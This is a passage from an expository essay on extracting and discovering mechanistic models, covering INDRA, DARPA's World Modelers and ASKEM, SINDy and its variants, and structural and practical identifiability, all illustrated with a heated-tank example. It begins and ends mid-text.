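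INDRA's *belief score*, its estimate of the probability that a Statement is correct, allows for this by assuming two kinds of error. With probability s the reading system gets a Statement wrong however often it appears, and otherwise it misreads each mention independently with probability r. After n mentions, the score is

belief = (1 − s)(1 − rⁿ)

Reach's results in the table suggest roughly s = 0.17 and r = 0.42. The formula then gives 48% for one mention, 68% for two and 83% for ten, and it never rises above 83%. A formula that ignored systematic error and started from the same 48% would reach 99.9% after ten mentions.

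A second reading system can raise the score further, because it tends to make different mistakes. Bachman and colleagues found that when Reach alone had extracted a Statement, mentions beyond the second hardly improved its accuracy. But their formula for combining systems treats the systems' errors as fully independent, which they acknowledge isn't true. For instance, four systems misidentified one protein as another because both are called TPP1.

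A high score means that the papers probably do make the claim, whether or not the claim is true. If ten papers repeat the result of one mistaken experiment and the machine reads them all correctly, the score rises just as it would for ten separate experiments.

Merging duplicates also doesn't resolve contradictions, which Bachman and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Some contradictions come from misreading, but many are in the literature. Others disappear once the conditions for each finding are included. For example, the mutated form of the protein BRAF increases production of another protein, MITF, while the normal form reduces it in pigment cells. These findings are both correct, but they appear to conflict if a program drops the word "mutated".

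Even with these flaws, the output can save experts a lot of work. Bachman and colleagues compared it with BioGRID, a hand-built database of which proteins bind to each other, and estimated that the output contained at least 28,600 correct interactions that BioGRID lacked. They expected an expert to confirm about six in seven of the missing interactions that scored above 0.9. This is a good result for a list of facts to check, but a model that needs twenty such facts would be entirely correct only about 5% of the time, if the errors were independent. Bachman and colleagues say that simulations of how a system changes over time still generally need manual curation.

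### Famine and the meaning of "significantly"

World Modelers, a later DARPA programme, applied the same approach to much less orderly subjects. According to DARPA's *World Modelers*, the first was food insecurity, which depends on factors including climate, water, markets and physical security. In *Eidos, INDRA, & Delphi*, Sharp, Pyarelal and colleagues (2019) demonstrate their software on a sentence about South Sudan, where "significantly increased conflict" had forced many families to flee in 2017.

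Eidos, the reading system, finds the word "forced", which signals cause and effect, and links the cause to the general concept "conflict" and the effect to "human migration". INDRA merges the result with similar findings from other documents. Delphi, the modelling program, then builds a graph with an arrow from conflict to migration and turns it into a differential equation. It uses net migration, a published statistic, to represent migration, and the number of recorded incidents to represent conflict.

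The equation also needs a number for how strongly conflict affects migration. Delphi gets a range of values from a survey that asked members of the public how much change they understood by adjectives such as "significant". The strength of the effect is therefore based on how people use English rather than on records of how many people fled. The forecast includes wide uncertainty bands, but these reflect disagreement about what an adjective means.

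Sharp and colleagues report that MITRE, an independent organisation, did a qualitative evaluation of a graph of about 20 concepts for DARPA. MITRE liked being able to trace each arrow back to its source and found the direction of the forecasts plausible, given the source sentences. It also found the choice of starting values and parameters rather opaque, and noted that some of the uncertainty in the reading was left out of the model. Agreement with the source sentences is a useful check on the software, but it can't show that the forecasts are right. Sharp and colleagues were still developing a quantitative test, which would mainly compare the models' output with past events.

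EMMAA's *ASKE Month 9 Milestone Report* describes a similar problem with another food insecurity model, built from what Eidos extracted from 500 documents. Its developers tested it with common-sense claims such as "droughts cause a decrease in food availability". The model passed each test with a single extracted claim, although the developers had expected some tests to require a chain of causes, perhaps from drought to harvests and from harvests to food. Authors often skip these intermediate steps, so the documents had already stated the effects directly.

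The programme's main interface, Causemos, left more of the judgement to people. It suggested arrows drawn from 40,000 documents, with the evidence for each, and analysts decided which to keep. Husain, Proulx and colleagues (2021), in *A Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics Approach for Qualitative Causal Modeling*, tested their own system with 20 East African analysts over five days. The analysts built causal graphs in 30 to 60 minutes, where the reading alone would normally have taken weeks. Five mentioned features that made them trust the system, and four gave reasons not to, including arrows with little or no evidence.

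The scenarios were fictional, so there was no real outcome to compare the forecasts with. The graphs also had to be acyclic, so no chain of arrows could lead back to where it started. That rules out feedback, such as hunger causing conflict that causes more hunger, or the feedback that produced the pulses in the p53 model.

### Reading equations instead of sentences

Many papers already contain a model as equations or code. Recovering such a model should be easier than building one from prose, because its authors have already chosen the mechanisms and the form of each term. Recovering such models was one of the aims of ASKEM, for which DARPA (2022) announced the research teams. The nine teams worked mainly on epidemics and space weather, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Chooses Research Teams to Develop Models and Simulators for Data Management*.

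DARPA wanted experts to be able to trace a model's sources and assumptions. It also had some reason to think that reusing models would be practical, because in an earlier programme the company Galois had adapted national COVID-19 models to local conditions. DARPA (2021) says this let local planners compare how well different models estimated the need for intensive-care beds and ventilators.

Terarium is ASKEM's main tool for users. A researcher uploads a paper, and the software extracts the equations and rebuilds them as a model that she can edit and run. DARPA's *Integrated HMI System* shows Terarium comparing two epidemic models from the literature. One divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered, and the other adds groups such as the hospitalised and the dead. Terarium's developer, Uncharted Software (2024), which also developed Causemos, says that the tool records every step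 from extraction to simulation, though this is the company's own description and not a measurement of accuracy. Writing for the same company, Crouch (2025) reports that one of the main design challenges was presenting the extracted model so that a researcher could understand and validate it.

Language models have made converting prose into mechanistic models much more flexible. *Automatic Generation of SBML Kinetic Models from Natural Language Texts Using GPT* (2023) describes KinModGPT, which uses GPT to turn a written description of reactions into a standard model file. Its developers also tried INDRA on their four test problems. It produced valid files for only two, and both were wrong. One had the wrong starting concentration, and the other, a model of HIV, had only one rate equation. INDRA's reading system was customised for sentences about molecular mechanisms, so the comparison probably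 overstates GPT's advantage. The tests also started from descriptions of complete models, which is much easier than starting from a research paper that omits much of the mechanism.

When a paper omits parameter values, INDRA fills them in from a short published list of defaults, so a user can recognise 100 per second as a placeholder. A language model is riskier because it can write a different plausible value for every reaction. Unless it also records where each value came from, the user can't tell which ones were in the paper.

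Suppose the woman with the tank gives a language model the safety leaflet and asks for an equation. The leaflet's doubling rule gives the form of the missing term, but not how much heat her liquid produces at 20 °C. The true value is 0.05 °C per minute. If the language model writes 0.005 instead, the equation looks just as convincing and, with a small adjustment to the cooling rate, fits her record almost as well. But it predicts that the tank's temperature levels off at about 61 °C at full power, when the real tank overheats.

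## Recovering differential equations by sparse regression, from 2016

Symbolic regression is slow because it has to generate each formula before testing it. *Sparse regression* needs far less searching because the user lists candidate terms in advance. The program fits a weighted sum of these terms while forcing most of the weights to zero. Most of the computation is least squares, the ordinary method for fitting a straight line. In *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*, Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) needed about four seconds of processor time per system, compared with roughly 200 hours in an earlier study of mostly genetic programming methods.

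The best-known method of this kind is SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics". Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced it in *Discovering governing equations from data*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. They assume that only a few terms matter in the equations of most physical systems. The method has five steps:

1. Measure the state at many moments, and write the readings as the rows of a table, X.
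2. Estimate how fast each variable was changing at each moment. These rates form a second table, dX/dt.
3. Choose a *library* of candidate terms, such as constants, powers, products and sines, and work out the value of each one at every moment. This gives a third table, Θ(X), with one column per candidate.
4. Use least squares to find the weights Ξ that come closest to satisfying dX/dt = Θ(X) Ξ.
5. Set every weight smaller than a threshold λ to zero, refit the others, and repeat until the set of terms stops changing.

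An action, such as a heater setting, can enter the library as one more variable.

### The tank without its reaction

Take six moments from the tank's record, at three temperatures, with the heater off and at 0.4. To give SINDy its best chance, suppose that the woman knows the rates of change exactly. Her library has three terms: 1, (T − 20) and u. Least squares gives

dT/dt = 0.0446 − 0.0934(T − 20) + 4u

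| T (°C) | u | True dT/dt | Fitted dT/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.650 | 1.645 |
| 28.5 | 0 | −0.760 | −0.749 |
| 28.5 | 0.4 | 0.840 | 0.851 |
| 37 | 0 | −1.538 | −1.543 |
| 37 | 0.4 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

This is almost the same as the nine-node formula that symbolic regression favoured, and it also fits the record well without a term for the reaction. The other weights can account for the reaction's heat because it rises almost linearly, from 0.05 to 0.16 °C per minute between 20 and 37 °C, and closely follows the line 0.0446 + 0.0066(T − 20). The constant therefore looks like a small steady source of heat, and the cooling rate appears to be 0.0934 instead of 0.1.

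Above this range, the line greatly underestimates how fast the reaction heats the liquid. At 63 °C, where both formulas have the tank levelling off at full power, the reaction adds about 1 °C per minute, but the line gives only 0.33. A verifier could still use the model to prove that the liquid stays below 80 °C.

The result also depends on the threshold. Setting λ = 0.02 keeps all three terms. Raising it to 0.05 removes the constant, and refitting gives dT/dt = −0.091(T − 20) + 4.06u, which behaves much the same. Raising it to 0.1 also removes the cooling term, leaving dT/dt = 2.13u, which describes a tank that never cools. If she had measured time in hours, every weight would have been 60 times larger, and none of these thresholds would have removed a term.

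Brunton and colleagues suggest using data held back from the fit to help choose λ. This would rule out the model in which the tank never cools, but it would not reveal the missing reaction, because the held-back readings come from the same record and also lie below 38 °C.

### A chaotic system and a vortex wake

Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on the Lorenz equations, a very simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

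dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The system is chaotic, so two runs that start from slightly different states eventually look nothing alike. The researchers simulated 100,000 moments and gave SINDy every product of x, y and z up to the fifth order, which makes 56 candidate terms for each equation. Of the 168 possible weights, SINDy kept the correct seven, with values within 0.03% of the truth. It still found the correct terms when the researchers added a lot of noise to the derivatives. But they left the states exact, and real instruments always measure with some error.

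Their most ambitious test used a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds vortices in a regular rhythm. The simulation tracked 292,500 numbers, which the researchers compressed into three. Two of them, x and y, measure the main patterns in the shedding, and z measures how far the average flow has shifted. Experts had taken about 30 years to explain how this rhythm arises, and their 2003 model contains products of two variables, such as xz. SINDy found similar equations from the simulated data.

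This is a good result, but the variable z also came from the 2003 work, so part of the experts' solution was already in the data. The result also depended on including runs in which the flow was still settling down. Once the shedding is regular, z stays close to x² + y², so the terms xz and x(x² + y²) have nearly the same value. When the researchers left those runs out, SINDy selected the cubic terms, which were wrong.

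### Noisy derivatives

Instruments usually record states, so the rates of change that SINDy needs have to be estimated from those states. If the woman's thermometer has a typical error of 0.1 °C and she subtracts two readings taken a minute apart, the resulting rate has an error of about 0.14 °C per minute. That is more than ten times the largest gap between the columns of the tank's table. Reading the thermometer every six seconds raises the error to about 1.4 °C per minute, because she divides the same error by a tenth of a minute.

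Messenger and Bortz (2020), in *Weak SINDy*, avoid differentiating the data by integrating the equation instead. For the tank, with weights a, b and c, the simplest version over ten minutes is

T(10) − T(0) = 10a + b∫(T − 20)dt + c∫u dt

The right-hand side needs only areas under the recorded curves, where random errors largely cancel. The left-hand side still has an error of 0.14 °C, but now it is spread over ten minutes. The full method first multiplies the equation by a smooth function φ that is zero at both ends of the interval. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from T to φ:

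−∫φ′T dt = a∫φ dt + b∫φ(T − 20)dt + c∫φu dt

The user chooses φ as a formula, so its derivative φ′ is exact.

Kaptanoglu and colleagues compared versions of SINDy on 70 chaotic systems, and this *weak form* recovered the weights best, even from data without added noise. With 1% noise, the ordinary version typically got the rates of change right to within 10% for only a few systems, and eight of its models could not produce any new run that even roughly resembled the real system. The researchers recommend the weak form in almost all cases. But in *A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025), a weak version had surprisingly large errors at low noise, although these did not grow as the noise increased.

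### Terms that resemble one another

Suppose the woman now suspects a reaction and adds 2^((T − 20)/10) to her library. Least squares recovers the true equation from the six rows if the rates are exact. Given her thermometer's errors, however, it would estimate the reaction's weight as 0.05 with a standard error of 0.38, which is too imprecise to be useful. She would need about 1,400 such rows before the weight reached twice its standard error.

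The difficulty is again that the exponential is nearly a straight line below 37 °C, so the other terms can approximate it. Statisticians measure this overlap with the *variance inflation factor*, which is how many times larger the variance of a term's weight is because the term resembles the others. A value above 10 is a common warning sign, and the reaction term's is about 38.

The problem is much worse in the Aizawa system, another chaotic benchmark. In *Fast and principled equation discovery from chaos to climate*, Zhang, Li and Carvalho (2026) found factors thousands of times larger than 10 in one of its equations. The factors rose tenfold as the researchers added data, and beyond about 4,000 readings their method found the right equations less often.

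*Ensemble-SINDy* (2021) deals with unstable choices of terms by fitting many models, each to a different part of the data, and dropping the terms that rarely appear. SINDy then needs significantly less data and tolerates more noise. However, this only helps with terms that appear in some fits and not others by chance. If the library lacks the reaction, every model in the tank's ensemble lacks it too, and their close agreement would be falsely reassuring.

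### How accuracy falls with noise and scarce data

Egan, Li and Carvalho (2023), in *Automatically identifying ordinary differential equations from data*, measured how much data SINDy needs and how much noise it can tolerate. They simulated eight known systems from 100 random starting points each, and counted a run as successful only if it found exactly the right terms. They compared SINDy, with an automatically chosen threshold, to their own method, ARGOS, which smooths the data, uses a different kind of sparse regression, and keeps a term only if the confidence interval for its weight excludes zero.

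The table gives results for five of the systems. The middle columns show how many readings each method needed to succeed 80% of the time when the noise was 0.35% of the normal variation in the data. The last two columns show the most noise each method could tolerate with 5,000 readings. The ARGOS figures are for the version that uses the adaptive lasso.

| System | Readings, SINDy | Readings, ARGOS | Noise, SINDy | Noise, ARGOS |
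|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear oscillator | 1,996 | 399 | 1.4% | 5.6% |
| Predators and prey | 1,585 | 1,585 | 8% | 16% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 795 | 795 | 16% | 11% |
| Rössler (chaotic) | 1,585 | 795 | failed at every level | 2.8% |
| Lorenz (chaotic) | never reached 80% | 6,310 | none | 0.5% |

The Lorenz row seems to contradict the original paper, probably because Egan and colleagues added noise to the states, and even 0.35% was too much once the program had to differentiate those states. The thermometer's error of 0.1 °C is between 1 and 2% of the variation in the tank's record, so it would be tolerable for the linear oscillator but far too large for Lorenz.

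In the Rössler row, SINDy succeeded with 1,585 readings at 0.35% noise but, oddly, failed with 5,000 at the same noise level. Zhang and colleagues found similar reversals with Bayesian-ARGOS, a faster successor to ARGOS. Given noise-free Rössler data, it added a false constant to one equation, but the error disappeared when the data contained a little noise. Without noise, the remaining errors (presumably from the numerical differentiation) follow a regular pattern, and the program adds terms to fit it.

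The researchers compared Bayesian-ARGOS with SINDy on seven chaotic systems. Bayesian-ARGOS needed fewer readings on all seven and tolerated more noise on six. Part of that lead may come from SINDy's settings. The researchers fixed its threshold at 0.1, which is exactly the true weight of one term in the Aizawa system, so SINDy would often delete that term even from good data. They report that SINDy typically omitted it when noise was low.

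Other ways of scoring are more lenient. *Towards a data-scale independent regulariser for robust sparse identification of non-linear dynamics* (2026) tries many settings of each method and records a success if any of them gives the true terms. This measures what a method can do at its best, but someone studying an unknown system would have no way to tell which result was right.

### A library without the right term

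For all seven of Zhang and colleagues' systems, the library contained the true terms. The researchers added sines and cosines for the one system that needed them. Kaptanoglu and colleagues also made sure the true terms were in their library, using polynomials, and explain that they wanted to test the fitting separately from the choice of library. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes what may be the hardest part of the job. *py-ARGOS* (2026), which presents a software package for ARGOS, still lists as a core assumption that the library contains the true terms.

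Using a much larger library is risky because more of its terms resemble one another. When Brunton and colleagues tested SINDy on a simple linear system of three variables, it identified the system correctly from polynomials up to second or third order, but adding fourth- or fifth-order terms introduced spurious alternatives. They suggest starting with a small library and adding higher-order terms gradually.

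A library can also contain the right kind of term with the wrong number inside it. In the tank's reaction term, 0.05 × 2^((T − 20)/10), SINDy can fit the weight 0.05 but not the 10. If the heat doubled every 8 °C instead of every 10 °C, no weight would make the candidate correct. *Data-driven discovery of sparse governing equations with parameterized operators* (2026) discusses extensions that estimate such inner numbers along with the weights.

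Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for patterns in the errors that remain after the fit. In the tank's table, the fitted rates are slightly too low at 20 °C, too high at 28.5 °C and too low again at 37 °C. The reaction causes this pattern, but a careful modeller would need a much better thermometer or many more readings to notice it and look for the cause.

*An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) warns that data from a narrow range of starting conditions can lead to the wrong equations. It suggests using physical knowledge to restrict the library when data are limited. This would help if the woman knew some chemistry, but restricting the library to the heating and cooling she already understood would guarantee the wrong answer.

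### The wrong variables

A single temperature may not describe a tank. At Himeji, the acid in the upper part was hot and stagnant, so a model would have needed the temperature at each height. How fast one layer warms also depends on the layers next to it, so the model would need a *partial differential equation*, which includes rates of change in space as well as time. *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations* (Rudy, Brunton and colleagues, 2016) extended sparse regression to such equations with a method called PDE-FIND. Its library includes derivatives with respect to position, and the important one for heat conduction through a still liquid is the second derivative of temperature with respect to height.

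According to *PDE-LEARN* (2022), PDE-FIND needs measurements on a regular grid because it estimates derivatives numerically. Estimating second derivatives amplifies noise more than estimating first derivatives. In *Automating the Discovery of Partial Differential Equations in Dynamical Systems* (2024), a relative of ARGOS found five equations in every trial once the noise was below about 3%. The regression used in PDE-FIND did better on simpler equations, such as those for diffusion.

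Sometimes the data lack an important variable. If the tank's reaction uses up an ingredient, the heat it produces depends on how much of the ingredient is left, which a thermometer can't show directly. *AutoSINDy* (2026) mentions one method that handles unmeasured variables, and another in which a neural network learns new coordinates that make the equations short. Learned coordinates complicate a safety proof because the specification limits the temperature T, but the equations describe the network's own variables. The proof must therefore also cover the network that converts those variables back into temperatures.

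### Real data and new equations

Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on real weekly sea-surface temperature data from 1992 to 2019. They used a neural network to compress the readings from 250 randomly chosen places into three numbers, and sparse regression to search for equations governing those numbers. They trained 150 networks and kept the 107 that reconstructed the temperatures accurately. Bayesian-ARGOS found usable equations for 82 of these and SINDy for 64.

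The analysed example has a cycle of 1.01 years, which is the seasonal cycle, and a disturbance that fades over about 1.25 years. Its forecasts remained stable for 250 weeks. It is hard to call this a new law of the ocean, because the library contained only constants and first-order terms, so the equations had to be linear, and because each network defined its three numbers differently.

Other recent work mostly recovers equations that people already knew. *A Unified Data-Driven Framework for Efficient Scientific Discovery* (2025) presents a method that works "entirely without prior expertise" and recovers the Navier–Stokes equation of fluid flow and the equation of an electrical circuit, among others. *Dynamics of tidal spiral arms* (2025) applies SINDy to simulated galaxies to "(re-)discover" their governing equations. *Robust Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics via Least Trimmed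 Squares* (2026) tests a version of SINDy designed for corrupted data, using simulated epidemics, simulated predators and prey, and the Lorenz system.

None of these papers reports a previously unknown equation that independent measurements then confirmed. Brunton and colleagues hoped that SINDy would help in fields with plenty of data but no known equations, such as neuroscience, epidemiology and finance. Nobody can calculate the kind of success rate used in these benchmarks for those fields, because that requires knowing which terms are in the true equation.

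## Why several models can fit the same data

When nobody knows the true equation, people mostly judge a proposed one by how well it fits the data. A good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because a different model may fit equally well but make different predictions when conditions change.

A model is *structurally identifiable* if noise-free data recorded for an unlimited time would leave only one possible value for each parameter. It is *practically identifiable* if the available data narrow those values to a useful range. Both terms assume that the equation has the right form. A program such as SINDy also searches for the form, and sometimes two quite different equations have the same solution.

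### A tank that could be twice as large

An engineer would probably start her model of the tank from an energy balance. Leaving out the reaction, it is

C dT/dt = −h(T − Tₐ) + ηu

Here C is the heat needed to warm the tank by 1 °C, h is the rate of heat loss per degree above the room's temperature Tₐ, and η is the heater's full power. Suppose C is 400 kJ per °C, h is 40 kJ per minute per °C, and η is 1,600 kJ per minute. Doubling all three doubles both sides of the equation, so the temperature changes exactly as it did before. She can work out only the ratios h/C = 0.1 and η/C = 4 from temperatures and heater settings, however many readings she takes and however good her thermometer is.

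*On Structural Identifiability* (Bellman and Åström, 1970) introduced the term "structural identifiability" for questions about how much measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal about its internal structure, and which experiments would determine the rest. *Identifiability and Observability in Epidemiological Models* (Hamelin, Iggidr and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition, which is that a model is identifiable if any two different values of its parameters produce measured outputs that differ at some time.

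Both versions of the tank give the same answer about how the heater affects the temperature, so the failure is harmless if that is the only question. But they give different answers about heat from other sources. A reaction that released 4,000 kJ would warm the first tank by 10 °C and the second by only 5 °C. An electricity meter on the heater would solve the problem by measuring η, which could then be used with the two ratios to calculate C and h.

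### Two epidemics with the same first month

The SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick devised, divides a population into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R). If each letter stands for a share of the population, the equations are

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The parameter β is the rate at which an infectious person infects others when everyone is susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery. At the start, S is close to 1, so the number of infectious people grows at a rate of β − γ. Early case counts therefore provide a lot of information about β − γ but very little about β or γ separately.

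A disease with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 per day and another with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 both grow by about 10% a day at first. If each starts with one infectious person in 100,000, the numbers infectious after 30 days differ by about 0.1%, which no real surveillance system could detect. But the first disease eventually infects about 80% of the population, and the second about 58%.

| | β = 0.2, γ = 0.1 | β = 0.3, γ = 0.2 |
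|---|---|---|
| Average infectious period | 10 days | 5 days |
| Reproduction number, β/γ | 2 | 1.5 |
| Infectious at the peak | 15% | 6% |
| Infected in the end | 80% | 58% |
| Immunity needed to stop growth | 50% | 33% |

The reproduction number, R₀, is how many people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The share of people eventually infected, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R₀z).

Suppose a government immunises 40% of the population at the start. The second epidemic then shrinks by 2% a day, while the first keeps growing by 2% a day. A planner who had fitted only the second model could prove that the programme works.

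*Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) also shows this with three SIR models that have reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 but fit the same artificial early data equally well.

Later data help, but slowly. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) simulated an outbreak with little noise in the data and measured how much a researcher would learn each day. After five days, the true growth rate was over 25 times more probable than before any data came in, but the reproduction number and the final size were still poorly determined long after that. The hardest parameter to learn was β, which planners need to know if they want to reduce contact between people.

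Mild and slow outbreaks were generally harder to learn from. Case and colleagues conclude that the better a control measure works, the harder it is to estimate its effect.

Doctors can often settle the matter sooner by timing how long patients stay infectious. That gives γ, and the growth rate then gives β.

### Testing for the problem

To test structural identifiability, software can use *differential algebra*. It combines the equations until only measured quantities and their rates of change are left, then checks whether different parameters could give the same coefficients. For the SIR model, suppose that officials can measure I. Write g for its growth rate, (dI/dt)/I. Eliminating S gives

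dg/dt = −β dI/dt − βγI

A perfect record of I would determine both coefficients, β and βγ, and therefore both parameters, so the model is structurally identifiable. The early data are so uninformative because, while I is tiny, the right-hand side of the equation is close to zero whatever β and γ are.

If officials record only an unknown share p of the infections, the coefficients become β/p and βγ/p. Their ratio still gives γ, but the coefficients alone don't give β. If everyone was susceptible at the start, β can be found from γ and the early growth rate. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) explains that p can't be estimated in the early phase, but both β and p can be once the outbreak matures.

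If the share of people who were already immune is also unknown, no amount of data on recorded infections is enough to determine β. In one possible epidemic, everyone was susceptible, β was 0.2 and officials recorded 20% of infections. In another, half the population was already immune, β was 0.4 and officials recorded 40% of infections. The second epidemic has half as many infections, but both produce the same record from beginning to end. The reproduction number is 2 in the first and 4 in the second.

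Hamelin and colleagues note that these calculations quickly become heavy for large models. The software also needs equations made of polynomials or ratios of polynomials, though a change of variables can often put a model in that form. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) analyses a growth model that contains the term rC^α, where C is the number of cases so far and α need not be a whole number. Treating the whole term as a new variable, with its own differential equation, removes the non-integer power. The same method would work for the tank's exponential.

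A *profile likelihood* tests practical identifiability. The modeller fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits the others each time, and records how much worse the best fit becomes. If the fit never gets worse, as with C in the energy balance, the parameter is structurally unidentifiable. If it gets worse only slowly, the range of acceptable values may be too wide to be useful.

Perfect data would determine the weight of the tank's reaction term, but the woman has only six rows and a thermometer with an error of 0.1 °C. Fixing the weight at 0.5, ten times its true value, raises the misfit (the sum of squared errors divided by the noise variance) by about 1.4, which is less than the 3.8 usually required to reject a value with 95% confidence.

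### Loose parameters and tight predictions

Some researchers think modellers worry too much about parameters. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of cells, each with about ten to more than two hundred parameters. They changed the parameters slightly and measured how much the simulated behaviour changed.

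For each model, the parameter values that give nearly the same behaviour form a region shaped roughly like an ellipsoid. In all but one of the models, the ellipsoid's longest axis was more than a thousand times as long as its shortest. The researchers call the short directions *stiff*, because a small step along them changes the behaviour a lot, and the long ones *sloppy*. Moving along most directions changes many parameters at once. In the tank's energy balance, multiplying C, h and η by the same number leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the region extends infinitely far in that sloppy direction.

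Sloppiness explains why fitting often fails to determine parameters. Even with ideal data that had 100 times as many points as parameters, most of the models had many parameters with an uncertainty above 100%. Sloppiness also explains how such models can still predict well. An earlier model of growth-factor signalling had 48 parameters, which its developers fitted to 68 data points. After fitting, the 95% confidence interval of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model tightly predicted how the activity of ERK, the protein in INDRA's example sentence, would change over time when another part of the network was blocked. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about interventions.

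Measuring the parameters one by one would have been much less efficient. The ERK prediction depends on 24 of them, and Gutenkunst and colleagues calculate that a biologist would have to measure all 24 to within 25% to match the fitted model's precision. If 23 were measured precisely and one were known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless. When a machine assembles a model from papers, rate constants that are each plausible, whether from different experiments or from a language model, can easily give the wrong behaviour unless somebody also fits them together to data on the whole system.

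I would be cautious about extending the good news to safety proofs, though, because fitting a model to data constrains only the combinations of parameters that affected that data.

Early case counts predict next week's cases well, but not the effect of immunising 40% of the population. Gutenkunst and colleagues put little trust in predictions from a single best fit, and recommend calculating each prediction from many parameter sets consistent with the data. They also warn that a wrong model can fit the data and predict successfully, for instance when one pathway in the model reproduces the combined effect of two in the cell.

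### Equifinality and GLUE

Hydrologists have argued for decades about why several models can fit the same data. They predict a river's flow from rainfall using models that have many parameters, and their measurements of rain and soil are poor. Beven (2005) argues in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* that many models, with different parameters or even different mechanisms, will fit such data acceptably. He calls this *equifinality*, a word that geographers already used for similar landforms with different histories. In his view, hydrologists should stop searching for the one best model, because the model that fits best often changes with the period of data they use.

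In 1968 Press generated five million random models of the Earth's interior and compared them with measurements such as the travel times of earthquake waves. The standard model of the time failed these tests, but six of the random models passed all of them. Press rejected three of the six as implausible.

Beven and Binley's method, *generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation* or GLUE, works in a similar way:

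1. Draw many sets of parameters at random from plausible ranges.
2. Run the model with each set and score its fit to the record.
3. Discard every set that scores below some threshold.
4. Weight the remaining sets by their scores, and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

The main objection to GLUE is that the user can choose almost any score and any threshold. A formal likelihood is the probability of the data given the model, while a GLUE score may be only an informal measure of fit. Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008) conclude in *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method* that GLUE fails to achieve its purpose when the likelihood is informal. A range that supposedly contains 95% of future observations may then contain far more or far fewer.

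Beven replies that GLUE can use a formal likelihood too, but that the usual ones assume the model's structure is correct. They also become extremely selective as data accumulate. With T readings and simple random errors, the likelihood is roughly proportional to the error variance raised to the power −T/2. After 1,000 readings, a model whose error variance is 1% larger than its rival's gets less than a hundredth of the rival's weight. Favoring one model this strongly is reckless when both are approximations, though it would be reasonable if one were true.

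Both sides seem partly right. A claim such as "the chance of a flood is below 1%" depends on the weights, and informal weights can't support it. A proof that covers every model in the set doesn't use the weights and depends entirely on which models the user discarded.

Beven wants users to set limits in advance, based on the errors in the measurements, and to reject any model whose output ever falls outside them. Sometimes this rules out every model. In one study of algae in a lake, the researchers had to widen their limits by 50% before any version of their simplest model passed.

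### One wave, two equations

With a discovered equation, even the terms may be ambiguous. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, give the example of a single hump of water that travels at speed c without changing shape:

u(t, x) = (c/2) sech²(½√c (x − ct))

This wave satisfies the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a standard model of waves in shallow water, u_t = −6uu_x − u_xxx, where subscripts denote rates of change in time and space. But it also satisfies the simpler equation u_t = −cu_x, which moves any shape along at speed c. A program that selects for short equations would choose the simpler one. A second wave of a different height would reveal the mistake, because taller waves travel faster under the Korteweg–De Vries equation, while all waves travel at the same speed under the simpler equation.

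In general, if some combination of the candidate terms equals zero everywhere in the data, adding it to a correct equation gives another equation that fits perfectly. For the wave, the combination is 6uu_x + u_xxx − cu_x. Scholl and colleagues show that when an equation is a weighted sum of given terms, it is unique exactly when no such combination exists. SINDy got the vortex wake wrong for the same reason, because z was almost equal to x² + y² once the shedding was regular.

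A thermostat can cause this problem in the tank. If it sets the heater to u = 0.02(40 − T) throughout the record, and we ignore the small reaction, the temperature follows dT/dt = 5.2 − 0.18T. The same equation describes a tank whose heater has no effect, in a room at about 29 °C. Someone who learned a model from this record could not predict what would happen if the heater stuck at full power.

Uniqueness also depends on how many kinds of formula the search allows. Scholl and colleagues show that if the law could be any continuous function, the data must come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values of the variables to determine it. The tank's record has nothing above 38 °C, so infinitely many continuous laws fit it but differ at 80 °C. If the law must be *analytic*, a class that includes polynomials, sines and exponentials, data from a much smaller range are enough. With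 the heater off, exact readings from 37 °C down to 30 °C would determine the law at every temperature. Real readings are never exact. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (Hauger and Scholl, 2024) extends the theory to noisy data and gives thresholds for judging when noise makes a conclusion about uniqueness unreliable.

### When few variables interact

Sparse regression assumes that most possible terms are absent. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, found that this sparsity can itself make the equation impossible to identify. They studied systems of the form dx/dt = Ax, where x is a list of n variables and the matrix A contains the strength of each variable's influence on itself and on every other variable. Mathematicians had already proved that one perfect recording is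 enough to identify almost every such system, but that proof assumes that hardly any entries of A are exactly zero.

Suppose a tank stands between two much larger ones, which stay at 60 °C and 30 °C, and gains 0.6 °C a minute from them. In one possible model, the whole gain comes from the hotter neighbour, at 0.01 °C a minute for each of its degrees. In another, it all comes from the cooler one, at 0.02 °C a minute per degree. As long as neither neighbour's temperature changes, both models fit any recording equally well. Sparse systems often have variables that nothing influences, and these may stay constant in the same way.

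If each entry of A is zero with probability p, the chance that no single recording can identify the system is at least

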